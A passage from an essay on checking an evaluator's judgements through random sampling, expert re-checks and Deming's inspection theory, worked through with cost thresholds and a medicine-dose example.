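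Sampling is also useful when quality is erratic. Suppose an evaluator errs on 0.1% of items in most weeks but on 2% in a bad one. With a threshold of 0.2%, the buyer should check nothing in good weeks and everything in bad ones. A random sample of 150 verdicts would contain no errors in 86% of good weeks but only 5% of bad ones, so it gives a fairly good idea of which kind of week it was.

Manufacturers hope to improve a process until they can stop inspecting everything. Papadakis describes several factories that had not reached that point after a long time and needed to keep inspecting everything indefinitely. The same may well be true of judgements about medicine doses, where errors are so harmful that almost no evaluator could be accurate enough for us to stop checking every judgement.

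### Where the checking stops

The expert who re-judges the dose can be wrong, and so can anyone who checks the expert. Deming (1972), in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions*, warned manufacturers against treating inspection results as absolute. An inspection, he wrote, produces only "marks on paper", and another inspector or instrument might produce different ones.

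He showed that small differences between inspectors matter a great deal. If each inspects 51 items, and results from the same inspector have a correlation of only 0.04, the overall average has three times the variance it would have without that correlation. In a survey of buried gas pipes, Deming and Morris Hansen had four inspectors independently examine about one hole in 20, so that a supervisor could compare them and retrain anyone who drifted. The differences between inspectors were negligible. A buyer with several experts can compare them on a few shared items, although they could still all be wrong in the same way.

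Adding experts therefore never ends the regress, although at some point another expert may not be worth the money. By Deming's rule, another $2 check to catch a $1,000 error is worth buying only if the verdict has more than a 0.2% chance of being wrong. If the evaluator errs on 4% of such items, the expert errs on 3%, and they agree, that chance is 0.13% and the buyer can stop. For a hard item, the chance is at least 4.4%, so the buyer should pay for another check. This calculation still relies on error rates for a group of items, and it assumes that the evaluator and the expert make their mistakes independently.

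A final appeal ends the regress in a different sense, by giving somebody the authority to close the case. The parties then know that the decision is final, but it can still be wrong.

Only direct evidence can settle a question about the item itself. Once somebody has multiplied 15 by 20, or software has checked every step of a proof, another opinion on that point adds almost nothing. The buyer may still have used the wrong guideline, weight or formal statement. For the dose answer, the buyer should therefore have somebody look up the guideline, weigh the child and do the multiplication, and ask the expert only about whatever those steps leave undecided.
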